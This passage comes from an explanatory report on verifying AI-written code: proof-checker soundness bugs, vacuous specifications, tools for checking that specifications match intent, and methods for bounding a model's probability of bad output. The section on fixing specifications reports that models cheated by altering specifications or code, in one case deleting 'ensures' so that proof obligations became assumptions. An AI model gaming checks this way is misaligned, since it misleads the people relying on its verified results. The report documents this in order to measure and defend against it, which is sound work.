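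Other proof assistants have had similar faults. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz episode on the blog Machine Logic, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. In Rocq, users can switch off the universe check, which prevents paradoxes of self-reference, within one part of a file. A bug report from Red Hat (2026) describes a fault in August in which Rocq restored the main setting at the end of that part but not the kernel's separate copy. Rocq then reported that the check was on while the kernel accepted statements that violate it, so a known paradox could be used to prove a contradiction.

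### Faults outside the kernel

Lean can also settle a claim by running compiled code and accepting the result. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, showed how this can go wrong. For a one-byte piece of text at an enormous position, Lean's definition gave the empty string, but the compiled version gave the whole original string. This contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

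The kernel worked correctly in this case. The compiled function failed, and the proof relied on its unchecked answer. Lean records this reliance as an extra axiom, so anyone who lists the theorem's axioms can see it, and Comparator, as EUREKA uses it, would reject the proof.

A theorem can also be true while the running program fails. Ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, reported that a Claude agent had tested lean-zip on more than 105 million automatically generated inputs.

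The agent found a serious memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but could write far more. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the error. The runtime is part of the trusted base, so the theorem about compression didn't cover it.

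The agent also crashed the program with a ZIP file whose stated data size was impossibly large. That fault was in lean-zip's own archive reader, about which nobody had proved any theorems. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, which is good evidence that verification worked where the developers applied it.

| Fault | Layer that failed | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lean, fixed on July 22 | Kernel | False theorems, but not through Comparator |
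| Lean, Collatz disproof | Kernel, and a separate fault in nanoda | False theorems, even through Comparator |
| Rocq, universe check | Kernel | False theorems |
| Lean, Fermat's Last Theorem | Compiled code | False theorems with a visible extra axiom |
| lean-zip, memory error | Lean's runtime | Unsafe program, although the theorem is true |
| lean-zip, crash | Unverified archive reader | Program crashes, although the theorem is true |

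### Can more checkers solve the problem?

Lean's developers have responded with quick repairs, isolated checking and more independent kernels. They had a fix for the Collatz fault one hour after the report. They merged a fix for the string function's memory-safety problem within about three hours, but the mismatch between the two answers took five days. They then reviewed the kernel more widely. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists several more soundness fixes from August, including one for another fault that affected Comparator users who didn't also run an external checker.

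Fixing bugs quickly is more useful in a proof checker than in most software, because anyone can run stored proofs through the corrected version, and valid ones should still pass.

The developers argue that the Collatz episode supports independent checking, since fooling both programs took two distinct faults. They are right, but the protection is easy to overestimate. If two checkers each accepted one false proof in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both would accept the same one only once in a million, but this doesn't hold when a person or a model constructs a proof to exploit a fault in each. The checkers must also be independent. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a checker for Lean written in Lean itself, but its code for inductive types follows the official kernel's, and it had the same fault.

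Another advantage of Carneiro's checker is that people can state and prove theorems about it in Lean. If someone proved that the kernel's code follows the logic, users would no longer have to take that code on trust. Some checker would still have to accept this proof, but it is a single fixed proof that people can examine closely and run through every available kernel.

It is unclear how well these defences will withstand stronger models. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* (2026) describes a $256 bet between two people on whether an AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before someone finds a flaw in it. Both bettors observe that Lean's designers didn't originally build it to keep out malicious agents.

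## When is a verified program still wrong?

Even with a faultless proof checker, a verified program is only as good as its specification. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, illustrate this with a request to return the maximum of a list. A simplified version in Dafny looks like this:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures m >= 0
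{
  m := 0;
}
```

The function ignores the list and always returns 0. Dafny accepts it because the postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. This specification is too weak, because it allows wrong outputs such as 0 for the list 5, 3 and 7, whose maximum is 7. It is also too strong, because Dafny would reject a correct function. The maximum of −5 and −3 is −3, which violates the postcondition.

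A good specification for a function that returns the largest number m in a list has two postconditions: m is in the list, and no element is greater than m. Each is too weak alone. A function that returns the first element satisfies the first condition, and one that adds up the absolute values of the elements satisfies the second. Together they allow only one output, because if two numbers satisfied them, neither could be greater than the other. A proof checker could confirm this argument, but not that the user wanted the largest number rather than, say, its position in the list.

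No proof can establish that a specification matches what a person wants, because intent isn't a formal statement. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, distinguish the set of programs that meet the specification from the set that meet the user's intent. A verifier can show that a program belongs to the first set, but only the user can say what belongs to the second. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep a single 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every repeated number and return 1, 3, 4. Each reading can be specified precisely, so a program can provably meet one when the user wanted the other.

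### Proofs that establish very little

When a language model writes a specification that is too weak or trivial, a program can pass the verifier without solving the problem. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls this vacuous verification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern to work from 2001 on model checking, where a property can hold for a reason unrelated to its purpose. For example, "every request gets an answer" is true of a system that never receives a request.

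A correct program can also have a vacuous proof. One task in Xie and colleagues' tests was to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program and Verus verified it, but the only postcondition was that the result has two entries. A program that always returned the same two numbers would also have passed. GPT-5.5 wrote a much more meaningful specification for this task, but Verus rejected its proof. A count of verified programs would rank the first attempt above the second.

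Preconditions and assumptions can also make a proof vacuous. If no input meets the precondition, any code passes verification because the proof covers no inputs. Verus also lets programmers mark a function so that the verifier assumes its postcondition without checking the code. *TLA-Verus* (2026) explains that programmers need such features to state facts about hardware, libraries and the environment. But if the marked function has the postcondition `false`, every statement follows from it, and Verus still reports no errors.

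### Acceptance, binding and fidelity

Vempaty and colleagues argue that a single "verified" percentage mixes up three properties, which they measure separately:

- The verifier accepts the program. The function that always returns 0 passes at this level.
- The proof is tied to the stated specification. A file may contain a correct definition of the maximum while the function has no postcondition that uses it. The definition then plays no part in the proof.
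- The specification matches the requirement. A postcondition may use a definition called `MaxCorrect` that is true of every non-negative number.

A simple check tests for the second property in systems that keep specifications and code in separate files. A function passes if at least one of its postconditions names a predicate (a true-or-false function) or other function from the specification file. It takes less than 10 milliseconds to run because it checks only names.

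Vempaty and colleagues applied it to a system that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025, in which a model writes Dafny code that a compiler translates into Python. They rebuilt this system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on each problem in three sets of programming tasks. The last two columns show shares of the accepted programs.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Accepted by Dafny | Has any postcondition | Postcondition names a specification-defined predicate or function |
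| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the programs Dafny accepted had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved basic facts, such as that the program halts, but not that its answer is right. On LiveCodeBench, Dafny accepted 92.2% of attempts, but only 55.2% passed the tests.

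The likely reason is the example in the original system's prompt. It shows a function without a postcondition, followed by test cases that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model copied this pattern. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the way people report results rather than the system, though they tested only one model family and didn't vary the prompt to confirm the explanation.

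The 1.9% figure is easy to misread, because the check can reject meaningful conditions and pass empty ones. It would reject the earlier Dafny function for adding odd numbers, since `total == n * n` names no separately defined predicate, but it could pass a named predicate that is always true. The 94.7% without any postcondition is stronger evidence of a problem, because it doesn't depend on where a programmer chose to write the condition.

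The second experiment used VCG, their own system, in which separate agents plan a program, write its specifications, write the code and prove it. VCG rejects any component that fails the naming check. In an early internal audit, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed it. For programs in Rust, VCG can require a proof for every component, so Vempaty and colleagues ran the fully verified programs on hidden tests:

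- On MBPP-Rust, VCG fully verified 1,080 of 2,080 attempts, and 124 of those programs (11.5%) failed the tests.
- On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, it fully verified 1,545 of 6,870 attempts, and 229 of those (14.8%) failed.

A verified program may fail a test because its specification is bad, but the fault could also lie in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that passes data to the program, a time limit or the test itself. A program can also pass its tests despite a bad specification. Vempaty and colleagues took the 1,316 VeriContest programs that had passed their tests and ran the benchmark's full set of checks, which also cover the specification. Only 535 (41%) met all of them. Since the code had already passed its tests, weak or mistaken specifications probably account for most of the failures.

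### How often do models misstate a requirement?

Xie and colleagues asked ten models to write Verus specifications from the English descriptions of 1,006 problems. GPT-5.5 did best, with 57.2% of its specifications correct, although it wrote working code for nearly all of the same problems. Claude Opus 4.7 followed with 27.2%, and the other eight models stayed below 23%. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 67% on the easy LeetCode problems to 33% on the hardest group from Codeforces, another competition site.

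Many of these failures are harmless because they are syntax errors, which the verifier reports. Syntax errors made up 72% of GPT-5.5's failures and 49% of Opus 4.7's. A specification is dangerous when the verifier can parse it but its meaning differs from the description's. By these figures, GPT-5.5 wrote such a specification for about 12% of all problems, and Opus 4.7 for about 37%.

Benchmark builders also write faulty specifications. Xie and colleagues had to correct 132 of their own 1,006 reference specifications, which experts and a coding agent had written. Breen and colleagues revised 14 of the 250 specifications in their Dafny benchmark. Amster and colleagues report that Bursuc and colleagues manually reviewed another benchmark, vericoding, and found that about one in ten specifications was too weak and about one in six translated the task poorly.

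Proof-writing has since improved quickly. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 proved in Lean that all the benchmark's programs meet their specifications. The model started from existing Verus specifications, so this result doesn't measure how well it turns English into formal statements.

### Trying a specification on examples

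Testing a specification like a program can reveal errors in it. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, and the specification is "the result is at least 0". For the list 5, 3, 7, the right output 7 satisfies this condition, but so does the wrong output 3, so the condition is too weak. For the list −5, −3, the right output −3 violates it, so it is also too strong.

Xie and colleagues built a tool, Post2Exe, that turns a postcondition into a program and runs it on right and wrong outputs. The typical problem had about 270 right outputs and 2,600 wrong ones. The wrong outputs came from programs with deliberate bugs and from direct changes to right outputs. Post2Exe could run 854 of the 1,006 postconditions and found 60 that were too weak. For instance, the specification for finding positions in a sorted list allowed the answer −9, −8. The other 152 postconditions used features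 it couldn't run, such as statements about infinitely many values. Two people reviewed each of these, initially agreed on 131, and eventually found 13 more that were too weak.

Tests can catch specification errors that experts miss. Lahiri describes a specification, rated "strong" by expert reviewers, for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and ruled out repeats, so an empty result always satisfied it. The fix was to also require that every shared element appear in the result.

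Examples can only expose a specification's errors on the cases they include, and somebody has to know the right outputs. Xie and colleagues took theirs from programs that an online judge had already accepted, but a new request comes with no such program. Lahiri proposes asking the user about a few well-chosen cases. The tool TiCoder generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. If the task is to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A "no" would mean that the user doesn't want repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The effect is large, but the study was small and used short benchmark tasks.

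### Asking the user to approve a readable query

Councilman and colleagues would rather have users read the specification itself. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for configuring computers remotely. The specifications are formal queries that resemble English. If a user asks to install the numerical package numpy in a new Python environment, the query includes `install numpy in virtual environment at /user/home/venv`. The user confirms that the query is right, and the verifier compares the changes the query calls for with the changes the program would make.

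The query leaves out technical details that a user may not know, such as the package's name on Debian, `python3-numpy`. Astrogator looks up these details in a hand-built knowledge base, which is therefore part of the trusted base.

Councilman and colleagues tested the Astrogator verifier on 1,260 programs that six models wrote for 21 tasks. Astrogator accepted 277 of the 334 programs that passed their tests, or 83%, and rejected 856 of the 926 that failed, or 92%. Of the 347 programs it accepted, 70 were therefore wrong, or about one in five. Of these 70, 61 would have worked under assumptions that were false on the test machines, and 7 did something nobody had asked for. Astrogator lists such assumptions so that the user can reject them, but nobody did this check in the experiment.

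The experiment also didn't test how often users would approve a wrong query, although the whole approach depends on their approval, because Councilman and colleagues wrote the queries themselves. They expect the approach to work best in narrow fields like system configuration, because a readable language for general programming would have to leave out too much or include low-level detail.

### Comparing two versions of a specification

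If two people or models formalize the same request separately, a solver can try to prove that each version implies the other. If it finds an output that satisfies only one of them, at least one version is wrong, and the user can decide which by looking at that output. For example, the always-zero program satisfies "at least 0" but not the proper definition of a maximum. The proofs are often difficult. Xie and colleagues compared preconditions with their reference versions this way, but considered postconditions too hard for current models and tested those on examples.

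Agreement is weaker evidence, because both versions may contain the same misreading. Councilman and colleagues asked six models to copy a file from one path to another, intending both paths to be on the remote machine. All six copied the file from the controller, the machine that sends the instructions. Specifications written by the same models might well have contained the same misreading.

Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, uses two models to compare a specification with the request. The first translates the specification into English without seeing the request, and the second compares that translation with the request. In one example, the request is to remove the front element of an array, but the translation describes an array without its last element.

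Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. All the faulty Dafny specifications in the set passed the verifier. On the Dafny pairs, claimcheck caught 94.5% of the mismatches and approved 91.7% of the faithful specifications, an average of 93.1%. A single model that saw both texts averaged 84.0%, or 88.9% when given the same guidance about what to look for. Claimcheck caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer mismatches when the translator could see the request.

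The advantage shrinks with better models. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a single guided comparison averaged 95.6% on Dafny, and a version of claimcheck averaged 95.3%. The examples were also short, and most of the mismatches came from deliberate edits, which may be easier to spot than a model's own misunderstandings. With either method, confidence that the specification matches the request rests on a measured success rate, even when a proof shows that the program meets the specification.

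### Fixing the specification before generation

A model can't weaken a specification that somebody else has set in advance, as long as a program checks for changes. This check is necessary because 36% of GPT-5.5's failed attempts to prove VeriContest programs had altered the specification or the code. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports that altering the specification was the most common way models cheated in its experiments. In one case, a model deleted the word `ensures`, which turned the facts it had to prove into assumptions.

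Serbanuta and colleagues accepted a proof only if its theorem statement matched, byte for byte, the one their system had produced. They also checked that their restated specifications still meant the same as the Verus originals. For 658 of the 1,007 problems, they could do this by testing the specifications on the benchmark's right and wrong outputs. For the other 349, they relied on reviews, some of which covered only a sample, and found no errors.

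Keeping the specification fixed ensures that the proof is about a statement somebody chose, but that statement can still be wrong. Generating the code directly from the specification doesn't remove this problem. Lahiri describes 3DGen, which turns the English standard for a network message format into a formal description. A compiler then produces a provably correct parser from that description. 3DGen has done this for 20 standard formats. The parser's code doesn't need to be inspected, but someone still has to check that the formal description matches the English standard.

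### What specifications usually omit

A specification can describe the right output perfectly and still allow an unusable program. A program that tries every possible order until it finds a sorted one meets a complete specification for sorting, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Most specifications set no limit on time or memory, even when the request does. For example, the problem of finding positions in a sorted list requires an algorithm whose running time grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, but the reference specification by Xie and colleagues omits this requirement.

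Breen and colleagues tested 127 verified programs, and 89 ran out of time or memory, partly because limits of this kind were missing. Translating Dafny into Python caused some of the delay, but the models could also choose slow methods that were easier to prove correct.

Specifications also often omit side effects. A postcondition about a function's result doesn't prevent the function from changing something else. Dafny makes programmers list the existing objects that a method may modify, but many specifications for scripts have no such list. One of the Astrogator tasks was to create a file if it did not already exist, and four accepted programs always overwrote the file. Another was to restart a computer if necessary, and three accepted programs always restarted it. Astrogator allowed these extra actions because the queries didn't specify what to do when the condition was false. Forbidding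 all extra actions would be too strict, since a program may reasonably install a missing tool before using it.

Finally, a proof relies on assumptions about the environment. Five accepted programs created the right directory but assigned it to a user who didn't exist on the test machine. Others worked only if a file on the controller had the same contents as the one on the remote machine. Such assumptions become harder to list when programs run at the same time or depend on other services. Lahiri considers it an open question what a postcondition should mean for a program that keeps responding to events instead of returning a single result.

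## How can the probability of a bad output be bounded for one prompt?

A proof about one program doesn't cover the next program the model writes. If people use a model's outputs without checking each one, they need to know how often it violates the specification. For a single prompt, that is a well-defined number. Fix the model's weights, the prompt, the decoding settings and a decidable check, and let p(y) be the probability of the finished output y. Then

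P(pass) = the sum of p(y) over all finished outputs y that pass the check

If generation always ends, the probability of a bad output is 1 − P(pass). A length cap ensures that it ends, and most of the methods below count an output that reaches the cap as finished.

There are too many possible outputs to compute this sum term by term. One can instead sample some outputs and bound the sum statistically, or add up the largest terms and bound the rest.

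### Counting failures in a sample

Suppose someone draws n independent outputs and x of them fail the check. The Clopper-Pearson interval turns this count into limits on the true failure rate. The upper limit is the rate q at which a result this good, with x failures or fewer, would have a probability of only α:

(n choose 0)(1 − q)ⁿ + (n choose 1) q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + (n choose x) qˣ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ˣ = α

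The true rate is then below q with confidence 1 − α. If there are no failures, only the first term remains, so (1 − q)ⁿ = α and q = 1 − α^(1/n). For 300 clean outputs and α = 0.05, q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or just under 1%. Three failures in 300 would raise the bound to about 2.6%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version that splits α between an upper and a lower limit, which gives an upper limit of 1.2% for 300 clean outputs.

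Solving for n shows how many clean outputs a given claim requires, which is roughly 3/q at 95% confidence:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

Generating three million outputs of 32 tokens each takes 96 million forward passes, each of which runs the network once to compute the probabilities for the next token. If one of those outputs were bad, the upper limit on the probability of a bad output would rise to about 1.6 in a million.

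Smaller samples often contain no failures by luck. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of passing 313 independent trials. The formula assumes that the sample size n was fixed in advance. Anyone who keeps sampling until the limit looks good enough needs a stricter method. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) reports that this increases the number of runs by only a small factor.

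### BEAVER's tree of partial outputs

Sampling uses only the text of each output. Someone who can also read the next-token probabilities can calculate exactly how likely each output is, which gives bounds that hold with certainty rather than with statistical confidence. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that computes lower and upper bounds on P(pass) this way.

BEAVER builds a tree. Its root is the empty output, each branch adds a token, and the probability of a node is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it. A leaf is unresolved unless it is a finished output that has passed or failed the check. At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable unresolved leaf. If the leaf is a finished output, BEAVER runs the check on it. Otherwise, BEAVER uses one forward pass to get the probability of every possible next token and replaces the leaf with one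 new leaf per token.

A toy model answers the question "Is 91 prime?" The check passes an answer if the last "yes" or "no" in it is "no", which is correct because 91 = 7 × 13.

| Step | Most probable unresolved leaf | Probability | What BEAVER does | Bounds on P(pass) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Empty output | 1.00 | Expands it: `No` 0.55, `Yes` 0.40, all others 0.05 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | `No` | 0.55 | Expands it: end 0.30, comma 0.25 | 0 to 1 |
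| 3 | `Yes` | 0.40 | Expands it: end 0.30, comma 0.10 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | `No`, then end | 0.30 | Checks it: passes | 0.30 to 1 |
| 5 | `Yes`, then end | 0.30 | Checks it: fails | 0.30 to 0.70 |

The remaining 0.40 of the probability belongs to answers such as "Yes, wait, no", which might pass or fail. P(pass) is therefore between 0.30, if they all fail, and 0.70, if they all pass.

An induction on BEAVER's steps shows that the bounds are always right:

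- At the start, the root is the only leaf and has probability 1, so the bounds are 0 and 1.
- Expanding a leaf divides its probability among the new leaves. The unresolved total stays the same, and neither bound moves.
- Checking a finished output moves its probability from the unresolved total to the passed or the failed total. This raises the lower bound or reduces the upper one by exactly that amount.

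Every possible finished output is either a leaf or a continuation of exactly one unresolved leaf, so BEAVER never misses an output or counts it twice. As with constrained decoding, the proof works for any network. The bounds are valid at every step, so a user can stop BEAVER at any time. To save memory, BEAVER drops very unlikely leaves and tokens, but it keeps counting their probability as unresolved.

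With some checks, such as one that rejects any text containing a certain word, every continuation of a partial output that fails will also fail. BEAVER can then reject all of these continuations at once.

### When does the search stop?

The user sets a tolerance ε, and BEAVER stops when every unresolved leaf has probability ε or less. Partial outputs of the same length exclude one another, so fewer than 1/ε of them can have probability above ε. With a cap of 32 tokens and ε = 0.001, the search therefore needs fewer than 32,000 forward passes.

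Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of expansion reaches the tolerance in fewer forward passes. A partial output is never less probable than its continuations, so any method has to expand every partial output with probability above ε, and BEAVER expands only those. But the tolerance limits only the probability of each leaf, so their total probability can stay large. Suppose a model always has two equally likely next tokens and never ends an output before the cap. With ε = 0.001, BEAVER reaches its tolerance after 1,023 forward passes. It then has 1,024 leaves of ten tokens, each with probability 0.00098, and the bounds are still 0 and 1.

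### Tests on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks of 300 prompts each. Each prompt included instructions that pushed the model to misbehave.

- **Privacy.** The model had to supply a person's email address. An answer failed if it contained any of 3,294 real addresses from the leaked emails of the company Enron. Answers could have up to 16 tokens.
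- **Secure code.** The model continued a C or C++ file from a point just before an insecure line. An answer of up to 32 tokens failed if it matched one of a scanner's rules for insecure code.
- **Toxicity.** The model continued a sentence for up to 32 tokens. The answer failed if Detoxify, a neural classifier, gave any initial part of it a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

BEAVER certified a prompt as risky if the upper bound on P(pass) fell below 0.9, which proves a failure probability above 10%. It certified a prompt as safe if the lower bound reached 0.9, and otherwise left it undecided. The table combines the results for all five models, for a total of 1,500 cases per task.

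| Task | Risky | Safe | Open | Risky according to the sampling verifier | BEAVER's forward passes per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | 768 | 641 | 91 | 769 | 19 |
| Secure code | 592 | 214 | 694 | 485 | 1,139 |
| Toxicity | 969 | 218 | 313 | About 128 | 538 |

The sampling verifier draws whole answers and adds the exact probability of each new one to the passed or failed total, so its bounds, like BEAVER's, are certain. On toxicity, BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many prompts as the sampling verifier did. On secure code, it certified only 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two methods agreed almost completely, but sampling needed 13 times as many forward passes. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on the two longer tasks.

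The gap on toxicity probably arises partly because an answer with a toxic opening fails however it continues. When BEAVER finds such an opening, it rejects every continuation at once, while the sampling verifier, as described, subtracts only the probability of the one answer it drew.

The comparison also leaves out statistical tests on sampled outputs. If a prompt's failure rate were 10% or less, five failures in five independent samples would have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. On the toxicity prompts, at least 68% of Gemma-3-12B's output probability was toxic on average. A user who accepts statistical confidence could therefore recognise most of these prompts as risky after a handful of samples, so BEAVER's advantage here is that its answer is certain.

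### How much stays unresolved?

BEAVER is much less useful for proving that failures are rare. To prove a failure rate below 1%, it has to resolve more than 99% of the probability, and for long answers it usually can't. Wadhwa and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on the secure-code prompts with three tolerances. The average share of the probability left unresolved was 39% after 219 forward passes at ε = 0.01, 25% after 1,161 passes at ε = 0.001, and 15% after 6,126 passes at ε = 0.0001. If that trend continued, reducing the unresolved share to 1% would take roughly 80 million passes per prompt, for answers of only 32 tokens.

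With 1,161 forward passes, one could instead sample 36 answers of 32 tokens. If none failed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 8%, far below the 25% that BEAVER leaves unresolved. When failures are rare, a statistical bound is therefore often tighter than one that holds with certainty, for the same number of forward passes.

Combining proof with sampling helps if the proof covers nearly all of the probability. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers ordinary programs that are proven not to fail outside a region of probability w. If the failure rate inside that region is r, the overall rate is w · r, so only the region needs testing. With w equal to one in a million, about 3,000 clean runs inside it would certify a failure rate of at most one in a billion. Sampling from BEAVER's unresolved leaves in the same way, with w = 0.25, would reduce the number of samples needed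 by only a factor of four.

Safe behaviour can be especially hard to certify because it can be worded in so many ways. In another test, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled written reasoning from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on toxicity prompts, then bounded the answers that could follow. In 301 cases the reasoning ended with a decision to refuse. BEAVER certified the answer as risky in 9 of these and as safe in only 1. Nearly all the others remained undecided because most phrasings of a refusal were individually below the tolerance.

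Decoding settings make a large difference. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the 300 secure-code prompts:

| Decoding | Risky | Safe | Open | Average unresolved | Forward passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling, temperature 1 | 103 | 53 | 144 | 24.8% | 1,134 |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 102 | 189 | 9 | 1.1% | 305 |
| Greedy | 85 | 215 | 0 | 0% | 27 |

Lower temperatures and truncation concentrate the probability on fewer answers, which makes the tree smaller. Under greedy decoding the tree has a single branch, so no probability stays unresolved. The main results are for plain sampling at temperature 1, so someone who deploys a model with other settings should verify it with those settings.

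### Searching only for failures

A search that looks only for bad outputs can prove a lower bound on their probability, but it can't show that a prompt is safe. Each bad output it finds has a known probability, and the total probability of bad outputs is at least the sum of these. The search can use any guesswork to decide where to look, because a poor guess makes the bound weaker but not false.

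*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the probability that a model continues a passage from its training data almost word for word. Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produces the exact continuation with probability 14.3%. Adding the probabilities of two slightly different versions raises the total to 35.8%. For 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, more than 10¹² versions differ from the original in at most two places, which is far too many to add up one by one.

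One method keeps the 20 most probable partial outputs at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the final outputs that are near-copies of a memorised text. This works well because the model gives memorised text high probability at every step. In one example with Llama 2 7B, the method proved a lower bound of about 1%, which was 89.4% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. It took about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, and the first 20 samples contained no near-copy. However, if the near-copies drop out of the top 20 along the way, the bound can be zero even when the true probability is positive.

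Nazeri and colleagues use the model's internal activity to look for much rarer failures. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to a prompt, average the model's internal vectors for each group, and take the difference between the averages as a "harmful" direction. Their program searches a tree like BEAVER's. It scores each leaf by its probability and by how closely the model's internal vectors point in that direction, then expands the highest-scoring leaf. When the check finds harmful text in a partial answer, the program adds that answer's probability to the lower bound and moves on. The bound is valid only if harmful text stays harmful whatever follows it. The program uses half of its budget to extend promising leaves with their most likely next tokens.

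In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B received a prompt for the ingredients of an explosive, and an output failed if it contained any of three chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling produced no failures and gave a 95% interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of failure. At temperature 1 with top-10 sampling, the guided search gave a proven lower bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷. For a similar prompt to Phi-4, the intervals from sampling reached 28%, and the best lower bound was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

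These bounds are sound, but they barely narrow the range of possible true rates. Every answer has some positive probability under plain sampling, so a lower bound of 10⁻¹⁴ adds little. The harmful answers are more useful than the bound because developers can study them and train the model against them.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own implementation of the guided search on 50 prompts from each of two tasks, giving both methods the same budget per prompt. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 8 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B and 47 for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 6 and 20 for the guided search. On secure code, BEAVER certified 19 and 18, compared with 12 and 13. A prompt counted as risky if its probability of failure exceeded 10%, whereas Nazeri and colleagues designed the guided search for failures too rare to sample.

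### Model checking with the unlikely tokens removed

Another approach uses probabilistic model checkers, existing programs that calculate the probability of events in systems that move randomly between states. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, built LLMCHECKER, which turns a model's possible outputs into such a system, with one state for each partial text. At each step, LLMCHECKER keeps the most likely tokens until it has k of them or their probabilities add up to a threshold α. It assigns the remaining probability to a dead-end state.

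One experiment with Mistral-7B covered the next five tokens after "The player won because", with α = 0.8 and k = 15. The system had about 255,000 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours. The probability of text that leaned towards male terms was 3.65%. That figure is exact for the retained tokens but only a lower bound for the model itself. If the tool kept exactly 80% of the probability at every step, the five-token texts it covered would hold only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the total probability, and the true figure could be anywhere between 3.65% and about 71%. A result of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model never produces such text.

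The same three researchers address this in a later paper, *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026), by adding the discarded probability back to get an upper bound, much as BEAVER does. They tested a very small model that plans manufacturing steps and has a vocabulary of 53 tokens. All its greedy outputs on the test set were correct. With sampling, the checker proved that the average probability of a well-formed plan is at least 97.4%. Most of the remaining 2.6% was spread over plans so unlikely that a far lower cutoff still left 1.9% unresolved.

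For a chemical formula model with 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, the average system had 13,150 states even though outputs stopped at 20 tokens. The checker found no chemically valid molecule for 110 of the 200 prompts. Spieker and colleagues point out that although finding a violation proves it can happen, a search that finds none may have missed one in the discarded part. They have not yet tried the method on long outputs.

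### The probabilities and the check have to be right

All the methods that give bounds that hold with certainty need the model's next-token probabilities, so they can be used only on open-weight models or by developers testing their own models. People who can see only a model's text have to rely on sampling. Each bound also applies only to one set of weights, one prompt and one set of decoding settings, and only up to the length cap. A bound with a 32-token cap, for example, does not cover an answer that becomes harmful at the 33rd token.

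The software that runs the model can return slightly different probabilities when the same run is repeated. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run, these differences changed the category of between 3 and 6 of 300 prompts. The proof treats the probabilities as exact, so its guarantee depends on trusting the software.

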